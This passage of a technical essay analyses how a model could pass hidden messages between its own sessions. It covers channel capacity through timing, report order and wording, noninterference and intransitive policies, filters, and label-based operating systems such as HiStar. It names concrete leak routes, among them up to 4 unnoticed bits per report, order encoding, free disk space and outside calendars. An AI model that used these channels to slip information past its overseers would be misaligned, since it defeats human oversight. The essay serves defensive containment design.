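Allowing silence adds more than half to the capacity of the yes-or-no output but hardly changes the report's capacity. Timing adds the most, so a designer who restricts the wording but lets the model choose when to send has limited the smaller of those two channels. If the model also chooses the order of the 50 reports and the archive preserves it, that order alone can carry up to log₂(50!) ≈ 214 bits. Code outside the model can remove both the timing and order channels by holding the reports until five o'clock and releasing them in alphabetical order.

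Two hundred bits is equivalent to 25 characters of plain text. Over 250 working days, an archive of the reports could carry 50,000 bits, or about a thousand words. If each session could read only the previous day's reports, the limit for any one session would stay at 25 characters.

The limit for the yes-or-no output is also harder to reach without anyone noticing. The facts usually determine the right answer, so a model that used every answer for an unrelated message would be wrong about half the time. All 16 forms of the report are acceptable, so a model could use all 4 bits without writing a bad report. Lampson's contrast between bad work and leaks applies here too. To estimate how much could pass unnoticed, a designer should count the outputs that a careful user would accept.

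These are upper limits, and the amount that actually gets through depends on whether the differences change what a later session does. The output types in FIDES set the same kind of limit, and Kravchenko and colleagues describe a fixed list of values as a low-capacity channel. To reduce the capacity to zero, a designer has to leave the model only one possible output or prevent later sessions from reading the output.

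### A construction with one label per session

The following hypothetical policy prevents later sessions from reading anything an earlier session wrote. It shows what full separation would require, and none of the systems discussed so far works this way.

Give each session a name, and give every store a fixed label listing the sessions that may change it. A store here means anything that can hold information from one moment to the next. The developer's instructions, which no session may change, have an empty list. A public archive to which every session adds reports lists them all. The policy has two rules:

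- A session may read a store only if the store's label is empty or contains that session alone.
- A session may write to a store only if the store's label contains that session.

Monday's session can't interfere with Tuesday's in the sense Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, because deleting all of Monday's actions and running the system again wouldn't change Tuesday's session. Every store that Monday's session can change has Monday on its label, and Tuesday's session can't read any store with Monday on its label, so the deletion doesn't affect anything Tuesday's session can read. Tuesday's session therefore reads the same data, takes the same actions and sees the same results. The same argument works for any two sessions.

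The argument is a special case of a theorem that Rushby proves for machines made of named stores. The theorem depends on three assumptions about the software that enforces the rules. A session's observations must depend only on stores it may read. When the session changes a store, the new contents must also depend only on those stores. Finally, the session must be able to change only stores it may write.

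These assumptions are hard to meet because many things that don't look like files can hold information. If Monday's session fills the disk, Tuesday's attempt to save a file fails, so the amount of free space can carry information between sessions. The list of file names and the state of a shared random-number generator can do the same. Rushby gives an example from Multics, an early operating system with security labels. Bell and La Padula's security model for it covered files but not the system's own tables of permissions, and two of the rules for changing those tables let information through.

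A missing store can also be much more obvious, such as a shared message board that the operator forgot to label.

If every store has a label, the policy gives noninterference between sessions, but few users would accept the restrictions. Tuesday's session can't read Monday's note, a spreadsheet that Monday's session might have edited, or a report that Monday's session published. It can't search the open web either, because a page might quote that report. It also can't read a contractor's reply to an email from Monday's session, because the reply may depend on that email.

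The user can also carry information from one session to the next. A user who has read Monday's answer may phrase Tuesday's request differently because of it. To keep the guarantee, one group of people would have to write the requests and another read the answers, and the two groups could never discuss the requests or the answers with each other.

### Sending the note through a person or a filter

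A more practical policy lets Monday's note reach Tuesday's session only through an intermediary, which could be a person or a fixed piece of code. Write A ⇝ B if A may directly influence B. The policy is then

Monday ⇝ filter and filter ⇝ Tuesday, but not Monday ⇝ Tuesday.

Rushby calls such a policy *intransitive* because it allows information to flow from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C. His example is an encryption device between a private computer and a public network. The body of each message must go through the encryption unit, while the address goes through a separate bypass so that the network can read it. No other route from the computer to the network may exist.

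Ordinary noninterference can't express a policy that lets Monday's session affect Tuesday's only through a filter. It requires that deleting Monday's actions leave everything Tuesday's session sees unchanged, including whatever came through the filter, so the filter could pass nothing on from Monday. Goguen and Meseguer proposed a way around this in 1982, but it was incorrect. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition of noninterference for such policies.

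Their idea was to delete fewer actions. Consider this sequence:

1. Monday's session writes note A.
2. The filter passes on a note.
3. Monday's session writes note B.
4. Tuesday's session reads its inbox.

The ordinary definition deletes steps 1 and 3. The intransitive definition deletes only step 3, because the filter took no action after it. Tuesday's inbox must look the same whether or not Monday's session wrote note B, but it may depend on note A. In the notation of the first section, let ipurge(w, u) be the sequence w after deleting every action that no permitted chain of later actions connects to user u. The system satisfies *intransitive noninterference* if

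view(u, w) = view(u, ipurge(w, u)), for every sequence w and every user u.

Two folders are enough to enforce this for the note. Monday's session writes to an outbox, the filter reads the outbox and writes to an inbox, and Tuesday's session reads the inbox. Rushby proves that such an arrangement is secure if one component can write to a store that another reads only when the policy permits information to flow directly from the first to the second. The three assumptions about the enforcing software still apply, so free disk space and file locks need the same care as before.

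The definition guarantees that Monday's session can affect Tuesday's only through the filter. It doesn't limit how much the filter lets through, so a filter that copies every note unchanged satisfies it. Rushby remarks that specifying what the intermediary must do is a separate problem. The definition also doesn't require the filter to have looked at note A, only to have acted after it. The two folders, not the definition, ensure that every note goes through the filter.

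A designer therefore has to assess the filter separately. A person who approves or rejects each note would probably stop a note with an instruction to email the salary file to a stranger. But they have no reason to prefer one of 16 acceptable forms to another, so up to 4 bits per note still get through. If the person instead rewrites each note in their own words, the model's wording disappears, although its choice of what to mention may survive.

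Fixed code can be stricter about wording. If a filter accepts only reminders that combine one of 8 tasks, one of 7 days and one of 32 contacts, there are 8 × 7 × 32 = 1,792 possible reminders, so each can carry up to 10.8 bits. This is more than the 4 bits in the report's form because the fields hold the reminder's content, but the user can check that content. "Remind me to call Bea on Friday" has exactly one correct entry for each field, so the user can see that any other choice is a mistake. If the code also rejects reminders whose fields don't match the user's request, the model can choose only whether to submit a reminder.

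Such checks work for simple reminders, but they are much harder to design for a summary of a long meeting, because many different selections of facts would be reasonable. A second language model could rewrite the summary and remove much of the original wording, but it would also make its own choices, so the designer would have to contain that model too.

### Operating systems that keep labels on files

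Operating systems have attached lasting labels to files since the 1970s. In the Bell and La Padula model, a program may read a file only if the program's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification, which keeps a program with a low clearance from opening a secret file. It may write to a file only if the file's classification is at least as high as the program's clearance, which keeps a program that can read secrets from copying them into a public file. Rushby shows that these two rules give noninterference if the labels never change and his three assumptions hold.

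On an operating system that classifies files, a file keeps its classification after a program ends, so the same check applies to the next program that opens it. In FIDES, the label map is part of the planning loop, and a developer has to arrange for it to persist after the loop ends. If an agent ran on an operating system that classifies files, the system could preserve the labels instead, at least for notes stored on the same machine.

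HiStar, a research operating system that Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues presented in 2006, labels everything its kernel manages, including running programs and stored data. It saves the labels to disk with the data, so restarting the machine doesn't clear them. Anyone can create a new category of restriction, but only programs that own the category can lift the restriction.

In one demonstration, HiStar confines a virus scanner much as an operator might want to confine a model. The scanner has to read all of a user's private files, and the user has no good way to know what else it does with them. A small trusted program starts the scanner under a new category, which keeps it from writing anywhere that unrestricted programs can read. The trusted program owns the category, so it can pass the scan result to the user. The restriction applies from the moment the scanner starts, whatever it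 reads.

An operator could start every agent session the same way, with a new category for each. Monday's reminder to order paper would then be restricted because of the session that wrote it, even though it contains nothing secret or untrusted. Tuesday's session couldn't open the reminder until a program that owned Monday's category released it. That program would be the filter in the intransitive policy, and the operator would still have to decide what it should let through.

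HiStar doesn't remove every timing channel, and its labels apply only where its own software enforces them. If Monday's session puts the reminder into another company's online calendar, Tuesday's session can fetch the same words without the label, unless the operator also restricts everything that comes from the calendar.
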